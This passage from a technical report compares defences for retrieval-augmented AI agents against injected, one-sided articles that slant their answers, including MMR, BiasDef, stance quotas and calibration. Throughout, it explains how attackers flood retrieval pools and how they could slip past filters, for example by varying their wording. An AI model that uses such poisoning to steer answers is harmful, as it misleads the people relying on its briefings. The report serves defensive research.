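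With five injected articles, MMR cut the slanted share of the top five passages from about .93 with no defence to .22, or from between four and five passages to about one. By that measure alone, MMR removed about three-quarters of the problem.

MMR also removed many of the passages the agent needed. On the clean database, the undefended retriever had a Recall@5 of .64 by Wu and Saxena's measure, or about three relevant ordinary passages out of five. MMR scored between .22 and .34, depending on the number of injected articles. With five injected, its typical list therefore held about one slanted passage, one or two relevant ordinary ones, and two or three that were neither. Wu and Saxena note that all the defences lose recall even without an attack.

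The next table converts their published percentages and ratios into comparable figures. The third column gives the worst-case number of slanted passages per relevant ordinary passage. The last column gives the average shift in the model's answers across one, five and ten injected articles, where 100 is the shift with no defence.

| Method | Recall@5 under attack | Slanted per relevant ordinary passage, worst case | Shift in answers |
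|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | .01 to .54 | 98 | 100 |
| MMR | .22 to .34 | 0.85 | 68 |
| SMART | .22 to .37 | 0.86 | 60 |
| BRRA | .01 to .50 | 20 | 95 |

SMART did about as well as MMR at retrieval and slightly better on the answers. Favouring passages that agree with each other doesn't seem to have hurt its results here, perhaps because opinion articles seldom contradict each other outright.

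BRRA let through no more slanted passages than MMR did, yet the answers shifted almost as much as they did without any defence. At worst, it lost 98% of the relevant ordinary passages, leaving almost nothing else on the topic to balance any slanted passages that remained. Wu and Saxena attribute BRRA's weakness to the noise, which they say barely changes a query's direction in a high-dimensional embedding. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the loss of so many relevant passages, which suggests that the altered queries retrieved a lot of unrelated text. Whatever the cause, a low share of slanted passages does not guarantee a balanced answer, because the answer also depends on how much relevant material from other sources the agent reads.

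### From the list to the answer

A fair comparison of defences uses the absolute shift in the answer's polarization score, which is a method's score under attack minus its score without the attack. Percentage changes are misleading because each method selects different passages and so starts from a different score. For example, a move from .10 to .15 is a rise of 50%, while a move from .20 to .27 is a rise of only 35%, although the second answer has moved further.

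Measured this way, MMR cut the shift in answers by roughly 40 to 50% when the attacker injected five articles, much less than the 76% drop in the slanted share of the list. When the attacker injected only one article, MMR increased the shift.

Much of this happens because MMR doesn't penalise its first pick. At least 86% of the articles written for these questions were both clearly slanted and closer to the query than the ordinary passages. When the candidates include only one such article, it is usually the most relevant, so MMR picks it first. With no other slanted article to penalise, all later penalties fall on ordinary passages, many of which resemble the first pick or one another because they are about the same subject.

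With one slanted article injected, the undefended retriever's top five still included about 2.7 relevant ordinary passages, compared with about 1.1 for MMR. The agent read the slanted article in both cases, but with MMR it had less than half as much relevant material to weigh against the article.

MMR's recall rose as the attacker injected more articles. Wu and Saxena attribute this to the similarity of the slanted articles, which leads the rule to skip most of them and pick other passages instead. The small pool may also have contributed. It held only 20 candidates, so ten injected articles would have pushed out the least relevant ones, leaving MMR with fewer off-topic passages to choose.

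### Different wording and different views

MMR can discard relevant passages from the other side because an embedding mostly reflects what a text is about. The two-number example from the start of the report shows how this happens. The query was (3, 4), the passage praising shared offices was (4, 3), the one praising remote work was (5, 12), and the cafeteria menu was (4, −3).

With λ = .5, MMR picks the remote-work passage first because it has the highest relevance, .97. The office passage has a relevance of .96, but its similarity to the first pick is .86, so it scores .5 × .96 − .5 × .86 = .05. The menu has a relevance of 0 and a similarity to the first pick of −.25, so it scores .12. MMR therefore picks the menu second and leaves out the opposing view. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and seldom produce such an extreme result, but MMR still penalises an opposing view for its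 similarity to the first pick. Two articles that disagree about the same policy can be closer in meaning than either is to an article on a neighbouring subject.

MMR can also treat passages that argue for the same side as varied. One pro-office article might discuss mentoring, another city-centre rents and a third data security. Their embeddings would be fairly far apart, so MMR could pick all three. A manipulator can exploit this by deliberately varying the wording and arguments, as Wu and Saxena's attacker already did to some extent. A DPP built on the same similarities has the same problem. Lowering λ would not help, because it strengthens a penalty based on how similar the embeddings are, not on whether the passages take the same side.

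### Why large models also shifted

Wu and Saxena gave the same retrieved passages to Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1. All three models' answers shifted by similar amounts, although Wu and Saxena had prompted them to think critically and form their own conclusions. The kind of question seems to have mattered more than the model. The shifts were smaller on two other datasets with narrower questions, where the attacker often couldn't write a passage that was both accurate and clearly one-sided.

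This appears to conflict with Usman's finding that one-sided documents had no statistically significant effect on the decisions of three GPT-5.6 tiers, but the two studies measured different things. The polarization score changes whenever an answer includes more of one side's arguments, even if its conclusion stays the same, while a forced choice changes only when the model's preferred option changes. Suppose a model's support for hybrid work falls from 80% to 60% after it reads eight pro-office passages. Its written answer could shift noticeably towards the office, but an agent that always takes its preferred option would still choose hybrid.

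The GPT-5.6 models are also newer than GPT-4.1, and part of the difference may be real progress. Progress probably doesn't explain all of it, because Yang and colleagues tilted the open-ended answers of Claude Opus 4.8, another recent model. Wu and Saxena's results therefore matter most for agents that write briefings, reports or recommendations for someone else to act on. They probably overstate the danger for an agent that picks one option from a fixed list, unless two options are nearly tied.

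### What the penalty offers against each kind of tilt

MMR and DPPs offer little protection against a hostile selector. If every candidate passage favours the office, they return eight varied arguments for the office. That list might be more persuasive than a repetitive one, since Naphade found that distinct documents changed a model's answer sooner than paraphrases did. If the pool contains a few remote-work passages, some may be selected, but neither method guarantees it. The operator would also have to compute relevance independently, because a hostile selector could supply false scores.

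Penalising near-duplicates works best against an author who floods the pool with articles, particularly similar ones. In that case, MMR cut the slanted share from .93 to .22 and roughly halved the movement in the answers. The same setting made matters worse against a single well-aimed article, and it removed about half of the relevant passages or more. Whether the protection justifies that loss depends on how often attacks occur. An operator could reduce the loss by giving relevance more weight, as SMART did on factual questions, but in the six-passage example slanted passages returned once λ exceeded .82. Removing only exact and near-exact copies loses much less relevant material and is a sensible default, though it would miss most of what Wu and Saxena's attacker wrote.

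When supply is skewed, the effect of a similarity penalty depends on the cause. If a search returns ten versions of one company's headphones with almost the same description, the penalty should make room for any other brands in the pool. If many landlords have each written a different article in favour of offices, there is little repetition to penalise, and the list will probably stay as one-sided as the pool. None of these experiments tested unintended skew, so this judgement is based on how the formulas work.

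## Measuring which side a passage takes

MMR cannot guarantee that one side won't fill a list. To prevent this, a system needs a viewpoint label for each passage, which might be a category, such as "for", "against" or "neutral", or a number between two extremes. The label can come from people, a small model trained for the task (a stance classifier), a general language model acting as judge, or the geometry of the embeddings.

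### People, language models and classifiers

Human judgments are the usual standard, but people often disagree about stance. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting, and all four agreed on only 37.5% of them. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three annotators rated 200 model responses on a finer scale. Pairs of annotators gave the same rating 54.5% of the time and chose the same side 75.9% of the time. People are also too slow to label passages while an agent waits for search results.

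On some material, language models do as well as a single human rater. In 94% of comparisons in *Beyond Polarization*, the model's label was at least as close to the consensus of three students as the fourth student's label was. Sentences about the war in Ukraine were harder. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) reports a kappa of .77 between two people (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but .62 and .58 between the model and each of them.

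Accuracy also depends on the subject. *MSME* (2025), a method that combines several language-model "experts", reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 85.1 out of 100 on texts about individual politicians, but 68.5 on Chinese social media posts about complicated recent events. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) tested Jev, a model built for structured decisions, and found that it struggled when a message's stance depended on the surrounding conversation. *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026) cites evidence that labels vary with the task, the prompt and the model, and even between runs of the same model. A filter that uses such labels could therefore assign the same passage to different sides on different runs.

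A classifier takes less computing power to run. Yang and colleagues trained a 355-million-parameter classifier on 1,898 documents and tested it only on topics absent from its training data. Its F1 score was .973 for neutral documents, .856 for supporting ones and .848 for opposing ones. Most of its errors put a document on the wrong side, which is the worst kind of error for a balancing rule because one side loses a document and the other appears to gain one. The classifier labels 20 passages in 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time Claude Opus 4.8 takes to write an answer, and in almost a second on an ordinary processor.

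In one case, these errors made a defence counterproductive. The question was whether electronic voting machines are the best way to vote, and two of the injected articles defended the machines by attacking online voting. The classifier labelled both articles as opposed to the machines because of their hostile tone. A rule that reserved two places for each side then gave them the opponents' places. As a result, the model received four slanted articles and nothing from the other side, whereas with no defence it received three slanted articles.

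At least one of the five selected documents was mislabelled for 30.5% of questions when the injected documents argued for a proposal, and for 23.3% when they argued against it. These errors usually made no clear difference to the average answer. But when the injected documents argued against a proposal and balancing was used without a debiasing instruction, answers to the affected questions leaned further towards the attacker's side.

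### Deriving the polarization score

The geometric approach needs no labelled examples. Ziems, Held and colleagues developed it in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) to audit search engines. Wu and Saxena built both their attack and their defence on it.

Embeddings reflect a passage's topic more than its stance. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) found this in untuned models even when the instructions specified a side. Training the models on stance helped but could make them worse at matching topics. The polarization score avoids this problem by comparing only passages about the same question, so the largest remaining difference between their embeddings should be the side each passage takes.

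First, a language model writes a set of anchor passages that answer the question from different viewpoints. Wu and Saxena used eight. An encoder turns each anchor into a vector, and principal component analysis finds the direction u, of length 1, along which these vectors vary most. The polarization score of any passage d is its projection onto that direction:

score(d) = u · E(d)

Here E(d) is the embedding of the passage. Suppose the office question has four anchors whose embeddings have two numbers each. Two favour the office, at (6, 3) and (5, 2), and two favour remote work, at (2, 5) and (3, 6). Their average is (4, 4), and they vary most along the direction (.71, −.71), which accounts for 90% of the total variance. Both office anchors score 2.12, and both remote anchors score −2.12. A new passage at (5, 4) scores .71, so it is mildly pro-office.

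The direction (−.71, .71) would fit equally well and reverse every sign, so the score separates the two sides without showing which is which. Any text also gets a score, even if it is unrelated to the question. The cafeteria menu from the earlier examples, at (4, −3), scores 4.95, more than twice the score of either office anchor. The score is therefore meaningful only for passages about the question.

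To test the score, Ziems and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write four articles for each side of 3,996 debate questions, then checked whether the score sorted them correctly. Accuracy ranged from 73% to 95% across 124 embedding models, with a mean of 86%. Random sorting would get a little over 60%, because the test accepts whichever assignment of signs fits better. The articles were also deliberately polarised, while real web pages in the same study were more neutral. A small error is more likely to put a passage on the wrong side when it is near the middle.

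Wu and Saxena compared the score with GPT-5.2's ratings of 350 passages on a seven-point scale from opposition to support. The average rank correlation was about .9, so the score orders passages much as GPT-5.2 does. No people rated these passages, so the correlation is not direct evidence about human judgement. To link the ratings to human judgement, Wu and Saxena rely on an earlier study, Topic-FlipRAG, which checked a similar kind of model rating against people. Rank correlation also ignores the distances between scores, so a rise in the score from .1 to .2 may not represent the same change of opinion as a rise from .5 to .6.

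Ziems and colleagues came closest to testing this score on people. They used it to order search results to be either as one-sided or as balanced as possible. Opinions moved towards the favoured side in the 118 sessions where somebody opened at least one article (p = .032). They found no clear effect when they included everyone, and people who choose to open articles may differ from those who don't.

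### Filtering by relevance and slant together

BiasDef, the defence that Wu and Saxena designed, identifies a flooding author's articles by their combination of high relevance and clear slant. It takes the candidate pool and tries many possible relevance thresholds. At each one it compares the polarization scores of the passages below the threshold with those of the passages above it, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

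KL = Σ L(y) × ln(L(y) / R(y))

L(y) is the share of passages below the threshold that have score y, and R(y) is the same share for passages above it. The divergence is 0 when the two groups have the same mix of scores and grows as the mixes become more different. BiasDef picks the threshold with the largest divergence, discards everything above it, and returns the most relevant passages that remain.

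Suppose a pool holds 20 candidates, five of them slanted. (Real scores are continuous, but two categories keep the arithmetic short.)

| Threshold | Slanted passages below | Slanted passages above | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| .80 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.23 |
| .90 | 1 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 1.27 |

BiasDef would cut at .90, discarding four slanted passages and one ordinary one. The fifth slanted passage would remain, but five ordinary passages with relevance between .80 and .90 would rank above it and fill the list.

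Wu and Saxena prove that the best threshold separates injected articles from ordinary ones perfectly if every injected article is more relevant than every ordinary one. If the two groups overlap in relevance, no threshold can avoid all errors. Having few candidates causes further errors, and the bound on these shrinks slowly, in proportion to the number of candidates to the power −2/5. Halving the bound takes about 5.7 times as many candidates, or roughly 113 instead of 20.

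On the benchmark of 452 controversial questions, BiasDef produced these results:

| Injected articles | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted share of the top five | – | .04 | .19 | .20 |
| Recall@5 | .56 | .58 to .60 | .48 | .49 |

Without an attack, the undefended retriever had a Recall@5 of .64, so BiasDef loses a little under half a relevant passage per list. BiasDef, as published, doesn't check for an attack first, so it can discard some of the most relevant passages from a clean pool. Under attack, it kept more relevant ordinary passages than any other defence in the comparison.

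The answers also shifted much less with BiasDef. If the average shift with no defence is set to 100, the shift is 68 with MMR and 16 with BiasDef. The reduction was 5.1-fold for Llama 3 8B and 8.6-fold for GPT-4.1. The filter adds 465 milliseconds on average, although that probably excludes the time needed to write eight anchor articles for a new question.

BiasDef can miss a passage that lacks either trait. A slanted article of only moderate relevance falls below the threshold, and it may rise in the final ranking once BiasDef has removed the passages above it. A relevant but only mildly slanted article is hard for the filter to detect from its score. Most injected articles on the main benchmark had both traits, but only 44% to 50% did on a collection of Reddit discussions, where BiasDef reduced the shift in answers by a factor of only 2.5.

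### Equal shares of slanted passages, unequal shifts

With five injected articles, BiasDef and MMR let through similar shares of slanted passages (.19 and .22, or about one per list), but answers shifted far less with BiasDef. Averaged over the three attack sizes, the shift with MMR was 4.3 times as large. Part of that average gap comes from the single-article attack, where BiasDef kept the article off the list for about four questions in five, while MMR made the shift worse. The single-article attack cannot explain the gap at five articles.

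One possible reason is that the slanted passages are distributed differently across the questions. BiasDef removed every slanted passage for over 70% of the questions. If that figure holds for the five-article attack, the lists for the remaining questions must have contained more than three slanted passages on average. MMR usually picks a slanted article first, and nearly all of its lists probably contained about one slanted passage.

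This difference would matter only if the first slanted passage moves an answer more than later ones do. Otherwise, the same total number of slanted passages would produce the same average shift however they were distributed. Naphade found that when a model changed its answer at all, one or two distinct opposing documents were usually enough, which supports the idea that the first slanted passage has a larger effect. If so, BiasDef should work completely on most questions and fail badly on some, and the average would not show this.

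BiasDef also gave the model more relevant ordinary passages alongside the slanted ones. Its recall of .48 works out to about 2.4 per list, compared with 1.1 to 1.7 for MMR. Counting only these and the slanted passages, 28% were slanted with BiasDef and 39% to 50% with MMR. This difference probably contributed to the gap, but it seems too small to explain all of it, since the slanted share was less than twice as high with MMR.

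The measurement may favour BiasDef over MMR, because Wu and Saxena use the polarization score both to filter passages in BiasDef and to grade the answers, while MMR doesn't use it. If the score can't detect some kind of slant, such as a selective choice of evidence, that slant will pass through the filter and won't be counted in the grading.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues avoids this problem by using one model to label the documents and another, GPT-5 mini, to judge the answers. When the injected documents argued against a proposal, MMR let through slightly fewer of them than a rule based on stance labels (0.90 per list against 0.99). Yet the answers produced with MMR leaned further from neutral (−0.148 against +0.038 on a scale from −1 to 1). When the documents argued in favour, the two methods did not clearly differ. So even with an independent judge, the number of slanted passages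 does not reliably predict how far answers shift. But Yang and colleagues tested a different defence from BiasDef, so it remains unknown how much of BiasDef's advantage comes from the shared score.

### Where a single axis fails

Some questions have more than two sides. The three office policies fit on a line, with hybrid work in the middle, but three candidate cities for a new office do not. If the articles for each city formed the corners of an equilateral triangle in the embedding space, they would vary equally in every direction and the choice of axis would be arbitrary. Ziems and colleagues suggest computing several axes and scoring each passage on all of them. An operator could then judge a list by its most one-sided axis. Wu and Saxena respond that most open debates come down to supporting or opposing a position. That is true of yes-or-no questions but less true of the choices agents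 often make between products or suppliers.

The axis can also be misleading if an operator saves time by computing it from the retrieved candidates instead of from separately written anchors. If a property firm had already flooded the pool with pro-office articles about mentoring, city-centre rents and data security, the largest difference between the candidates could be their subject rather than their stance. The score would then separate articles about mentoring from articles about rents, and a list balanced on that axis could consist entirely of pro-office articles. Separate anchors avoid this, but the model that writes them determines which disagreement counts as the main one.

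Even a perfect stance label contains no information about who wrote a passage or why. Suppose most articles about returning to the office mildly favour hybrid work, and a disability organisation publishes five that address the question directly and argue for remote work. Like a flooding author's articles, these five would be unusually relevant and sit together at one end of the axis, so BiasDef could discard them all. Wu and Saxena define bias as a shift away from what the retriever would have returned without the attack, so they do not need to define neutrality. But an operator searching the live web has no clean version of the index for comparison, and cannot tell from relevance and slant alone whether such a cluster is an attack or a sincere minority view.

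## Holding the mix of viewpoints to a target

BiasDef relies on guessing which passages an attacker planted, so it can mistakenly discard sincere minority views. Calibration sets the share of the list that each side should fill, without trying to identify planted passages. A disability organisation's articles and a property firm's articles therefore get the same treatment, but the operator has to decide what the right shares are.

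### Steck's calibrated recommendations

Calibration in this sense comes from film recommendation. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of a user who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. A recommender optimized only for accuracy may well give this user ten romances and no action films. If it has only the user's genre proportions to predict from, predicting romance every time is right 70% of the time, while predicting the two genres in 70/30 proportions is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

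Knowing more about individual films doesn't necessarily help. In MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, the top film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely a choice as the tenth. This user is 2.33 times as likely to pick a romance as an action film, so even the tenth romance is a more likely choice than the top action film.

To correct this, Steck compares two distributions. The target p gives each genre's share of the user's viewing history, and q gives its share of the recommended list. Recent films can count for more in p, and the top places can count for more in q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which BiasDef also uses, measures the gap:

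C(p, q) = Σ p(g) × ln(p(g) / q̃(g)), with q̃(g) = (1 − α) × q(g) + α × p(g)

The sum runs over the genres g. Without the smoothing in q̃, a single genre missing from the list would make the divergence infinite. Steck sets α to .01. The method then looks for the list with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × (sum of the relevance scores) − λ × C(p, q)

Here λ = 0 means relevance alone and λ = 1 means calibration alone, which is the reverse of λ in MMR. As with MMR, a greedy procedure fills the list one item at a time.

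Steck tested this on about 10 million film plays by 140,000 users. Recall in the table measures how well the list recovered plays left out of the recommender's training data.

| λ | Recall@10 | Divergence of top 10 | Recall@50 | Divergence of top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .209 | .677 | .464 | .185 |
| .2 | .209 | .465 | .464 | .171 |
| .5 | .199 | .274 | .464 | .141 |
| .8 | .170 | .128 | .463 | .092 |
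| .95 | .121 | .065 | .453 | .037 |
| .99 | .090 | .054 | .417 | .009 |

At λ = .5, the divergence of the top ten fell by 60% and recall by only 5%. At λ = .99, recall fell by more than half. As λ rose, recall held up much longer for the top 50, because a long list can include minor genres without dropping the best films. An agent that reads five or eight passages is closer to the top-ten case.

*Calibrated Recommendations*, a later survey by Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), reviewed 53 papers on the method. Of these, 88% tested it only on recorded data, and most used film data. The survey found only one field test, which calibrated the popularity of the recommended items. In that test, the method promoted less popular items without reducing the click-through rate. This is encouraging, but click-through rate is a poor measure of whether an agent got the passages it needed. The survey also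 found no settled way to choose λ.

### From film genres to viewpoints

An operator calibrates viewpoints by replacing genre tags with stance labels. Search alone often misses some sides of a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) cites BERDS, a benchmark in which retrievers found every perspective on a question in only 40% of cases.

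Suppose the target for the office question is an even split between the two viewpoints, and the agent has room for five passages. The pool holds five office passages with relevance scores of .95, .94, .93, .92 and .91, and three remote-work passages with scores of .85, .80 and .78.

| Office–remote split | Divergence | Total relevance | Values of λ at which it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.96 | 4.65 | below .03 |
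| 4–1 | .22 | 4.59 | .03 to .38 |
| 3–2 | .02 | 4.47 | above .38 |

Including the first remote-work passage removes almost nine-tenths of the divergence, so even a light penalty keeps one side from disappearing altogether. MMR cannot guarantee this. Moving from a 4–1 split to 3–2 takes a much heavier penalty. These results assume that the pool contains some remote-work passages and that they are labeled correctly.

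Steck states that the greedy procedure reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value of a closely related objective. *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention* (Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos, 2023) shows that this objective can be negative for the greedy list and positive for the best list, which makes a percentage guarantee meaningless. The flaw hardly matters for a short list with two sides. A list of five passages can be split between them in only six ways, so a program can take the most relevant passages for each split and compare the six totals.

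A more practical difficulty is that the Kullback–Leibler divergence treats viewpoints as unrelated categories, although hybrid work lies between the other two policies. Agrawal and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Suppose the target is 40% office, 20% hybrid and 40% remote:

| Office, hybrid and remote passages | KL divergence | Wasserstein distance |
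|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | .11 | .4 |
| 3, 0, 2 | .76 | .2 |

The two measures rank the lists differently. The divergence heavily penalises the second list for leaving out the compromise. The first list is further from the target by the Wasserstein distance, because a fifth of it has to move two steps, from office to remote, instead of one. An operator who wants every option to appear should use the divergence, and one who mainly fears a lean to one side should use the distance.

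### A fixed quota under attack

Yang and colleagues compared MMR with a stance-based rule, which is the strictest form of calibration and has no λ. Of the five documents the model reads, two must support the proposal, two must oppose it and one must be neutral. The rule takes the highest-ranked documents of each kind from the top 20, continuing down to rank 50 if there aren't enough of one kind. It then fills any remaining places by rank, regardless of stance.

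Yang and colleagues tested the rule with Claude Opus 4.8 on 210 questions from 42 controversial topics and scored its answers from −1 (opposing) to 1 (supporting). In the heaviest attack, the injected documents averaged 18.9% of the debate articles on a topic. The table shows the average score with no defence, with the quota, and with the quota plus the instruction to weigh both sides equally.

| Injected documents | No defence | Quota | Quota and instruction |
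|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | .373 | .153 | .024 |
| Opposing | −.325 | .038 | .019 |

The quota alone removed 59% of the tilt from supporting documents and 88% of the tilt from opposing ones. The tilt that remained with supporting documents was too large to attribute to chance. Yang and colleagues tested the quota at four strengths of attack in each direction, and the average score was slightly positive all eight times, even when every injected document argued against the proposal. Only one of the eight scores clearly differed from zero, but the pattern suggests that the model or the ordinary documents had a mild lean of their own, which a balanced list does not cancel.

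With the instruction added, the method also worked on models from DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot and Google. Tilt fell clearly in seven of the eight combinations of model and direction. But the average can be near zero even when individual answers are one-sided, since a model that supported half of the proposals and opposed the other half would score 0.

The rule's last step is a weak point. If a hostile selector keeps every opposing document out of the top 50, the rule fills the list with whatever is there, and the agent isn't told that anything is missing. It would be safer to leave the places empty or tell the agent that the search found nothing on one side.

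### Balanced feeds and balanced dossiers

Usman also gave agents balanced material, and the June results seemed to strongly support this approach. A balanced feed raised Llama 3.2-3B's remote-first rate from 50% to 95% with posts written by Claude and from 5% to 65% with posts written by Gemma, but Gemma 4 showed no recovery.

But each "balanced" batch contained two slanted posts and three random ones that weren't chosen to argue the opposite side, so the experiment tested dilution more than calibration. The dose experiment supports this reading. With two slanted posts per batch, Llama's remote-first rate was 90%, about the same as with the "balanced" feed.

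The October revision included a truly even mix. In the experiment with a matched pool, one feed held 40 office posts and 10 neutral ones, and another held 20 office, 20 remote and 10 neutral. Llama switched to hybrid work in 34 of 50 runs after the first feed and in none after the second. This is better evidence that an even selection prevents steering, but Llama also chose remote-first in every run after a feed slanted towards remote work. Its default was strong enough that a less even mix might also have prevented the switch. Gemma 4 chose hybrid after every feed, so there was no steering for the even mix to prevent.

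Models' decisions shifted even when the documents they read were balanced. Usman gave seven open-weight model families a static dossier of 20 office documents, 20 remote-work documents and 5 neutral ones, and compared their decisions with those they made without any documents. If moving from one option to the next counts as 1, the average shift ranged from .117 to .483, with OLMo 3 shifting the most. These averages ignore direction, so chance variation alone would push them above zero. The smallest may be mostly noise, but OLMo 3's shift of almost half a step is harder to explain that way.

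The balanced dossier did not necessarily mislead OLMo 3. A model's unaided choice reflects its training data, which there is no particular reason to consider neutral, and reading good arguments from both sides is a reasonable basis for changing that choice. So an operator cannot test a balanced list by checking whether the agent's decision stays the same.

### Alternating results for human voters

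People also respond to how viewpoints are arranged. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) recruited 3,600 people online, most of them in the United States. Participants were asked to choose between David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main candidates for prime minister in Britain's 2015 election. They read short neutral biographies, said how they would vote, searched for up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine, and then voted again.

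Everyone had access to the same 30 real web pages, half favouring each candidate. One group saw the most pro-Cameron pages first and the most pro-Miliband pages last. A second group saw the reverse order, and a third saw results that alternated between the two candidates.

In the two slanted groups, the number of people voting for the favoured candidate rose by 39.0%. The rise was 22.1% when a banner told people which candidate the results favoured, and 13.8% when a label beside each result also showed whom that page favoured. The labels led people to spend more time on lower-ranked pages. Only the alternating order eliminated the effect.

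That last result is partly true by construction, since an order that favours nobody has no favoured candidate to gain votes. The figures for the warnings are more informative. Even a label on every result left about a third of the effect, so changing the ranking did more than warning people about it. Noticing the slant didn't protect people either, since among those who saw no warning, the 8.1% who complained of bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than the rest.

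Alternating viewpoints in a ranked list matters for agents that search for themselves. Order had almost no effect when Usman's agents read every post, but Xiao and Yu's searching agents were much more likely to adopt a wrong answer when the document supporting it came first. A list that gives each side an equal share could therefore still bias such an agent if one side held all the top places.

Steck's method can take account of this by weighting each place. Suppose place i counts for 1/log₂(i + 1), as in NDCG, and the list holds three office passages and two remote-work ones:

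| Order of the five passages | Office share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| Office, office, office, remote, remote | 72% |
| Office, remote, office, remote, office | 64% |
| Remote, office, office, remote, office | 51% |

Simple alternation still gives an advantage to the side that goes first. If relevance decides who goes first, it will usually be a flooding author. Letting the side with fewer passages go first brings this list close to even.

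### Where the target comes from

All of these experiments used an even or nearly even mix as the target. Steck's original target instead came from the user's own history, which suits a shopping agent whose owner has always bought running shoes from the same three brands. For an agent advising on office policy, the history would be the documents it read before, and the same selector probably chose those too. If 90% of them favoured the office, calibration would aim for 90% again. Giving recent items more weight, as Steck's formula allows, would make it even easier for a manipulator to move the target.

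New subjects have no history at all, a gap that Corrêa da Silva and Jannach call the cold-start problem. They also point out that calibration can reduce variety for a user whose past interests were narrow. Steck recognised the risk of trapping people in their old tastes and recommended blending the history with a broader distribution p₀:

blended target = β × p₀ + (1 − β) × p

With β = .5 and an even p₀, a 90/10 history gives a target of 70/30, so half of the manipulator's influence remains.

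Another option is to match the corpus, meaning everything the system could have retrieved. Agrawal and colleagues argue that on matters of opinion, each view should appear in proportion to its prevalence there. They used a language model to label the opinions in seller-forum posts and hotel reviews before indexing them. This brought the mix of positive and negative passages in search results 18% to 48% closer to the mix in the corpus. Human judges preferred the resulting answers in 79.2% of 48 comparisons on the forum data. The researchers chose subjects on which opinion was divided, so the results may overstate the gain.

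A corpus target inherits any bias in the corpus. If ten articles support each side and a property firm adds twenty for the office, the target moves from 50/50 to 75/25. The best match in a list of five is then four passages for the office and one for remote work, with a divergence from the target of .007, compared with .049 for a 3–2 split. An unmanipulated ranking that happened to return 3–2 would now count as miscalibrated, and the rule would adjust it in the firm's favour. A corpus target also preserves unintended skew, such as when landlords write most of the articles. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a corpus may be a biased sample of the underlying population.

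Steck's formula makes it hard to remove the other side completely. If α = .01 and relevance is ignored, an all-office list becomes the best match only once remote work falls to about 3.3% of the corpus. If there were ten remote-work articles, the firm would have to add about 280 office articles to reach that point. The formula also overrepresents rare views in short lists. A view with 5% of the articles gets one of five places, four times its share.

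A target set by experts is harder to shift by publishing more articles, because the articles don't change what the experts think. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe a method in which domain experts set one target for the whole system, and the system blends it with each user's own target. The operator still has to choose the experts, and a manipulator could try to influence that choice. Expert surveys also go out of date, and few exist for questions as specific as whether one company should close its second office.

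An even split can be set as the target without any data, and adding documents can't change it. But it depends on how the sides are defined. If the query asks whether staff should attend four days a week or five, an evenly split list contains no case for remote work. Influence over the mix then shifts from the ranking to whoever phrases the question, or to the model that writes the anchor passages for a polarization score.

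### When the evidence is lopsided

An even target can also make the evidence look more divided than it is. If 40 of 50 sound studies favour the office, an agent given a quota of two supporting and two opposing passages still sees a tie. The minority view may gain more influence than the extra passages alone would give it, because Naphade found that models that first read one document from each side responded much less to what they read next.

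A ranking can meet its target mix of viewpoints and still include harmful health information. Epstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which half of the search results were anti-vaccination websites. That list exactly matches an even target, yet the researchers who built it were looking for ways to limit the harm from the anti-vaccination half. General warnings about misleading information did little unless they came with clear factual information.

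Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting their quota to questions with no single accepted answer and genuine evidence on several sides. Agrawal and colleagues make a similar distinction. Retrieval should converge on the one correct value for the corporate tax rate, but small-business owners disagree about the rate, and a system that reports a single opinion hides that disagreement.

Many decisions that people give to agents involve both kinds of question. Whether remote work raises staff turnover is an empirical question, so the passages on it should reflect the weight of the research. How much turnover a company should accept in exchange for better mentoring depends on its priorities, so giving each side equal space makes more sense. An agent could search for the two separately, with a different target for each. It would then need a way to tell which kind of question it faces,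 and a manipulator with a weak case would gain from making a settled question look open.

Usman, Yang and colleagues, and Epstein and colleagues all chose subjects on which reasonable people disagree, so none of them measured how far an even list misleads an agent when one side is right. Until someone measures this, an operator has better grounds for guaranteeing each serious view at least one place than for forcing equal numbers. In the office example, that first place removed almost nine-tenths of the divergence, and a 4–1 list happens to match the split of 40 studies against 10.

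## Spreading exposure fairly across sources

Exposure fairness requires only that equally relevant items receive equal attention, whichever side they take. Unlike a viewpoint quota, it works without labeling each passage's viewpoint or choosing a target. Researchers developed it to benefit the people whose work a system ranks, such as job applicants, sellers and journalists, so any protection it gives an agent is a side effect.

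### Equal attention for equal relevance

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine a website that shows employers six applicants for a software job. Three men have relevance scores of .80, .79 and .78, and three women have .77, .76 and .75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first. If the applicant in place j receives attention worth 1/log₂(1 + j), as in NDCG, the men average .71 and the women .39. A gap of .03 in average relevance has become a gap of 45% in attention. (Singh and Joachims give 30%, which is closer to the absolute difference between the averages.)

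They define an item's exposure as

exposure(d) = Σ (probability that d is in place j) × (attention at place j)

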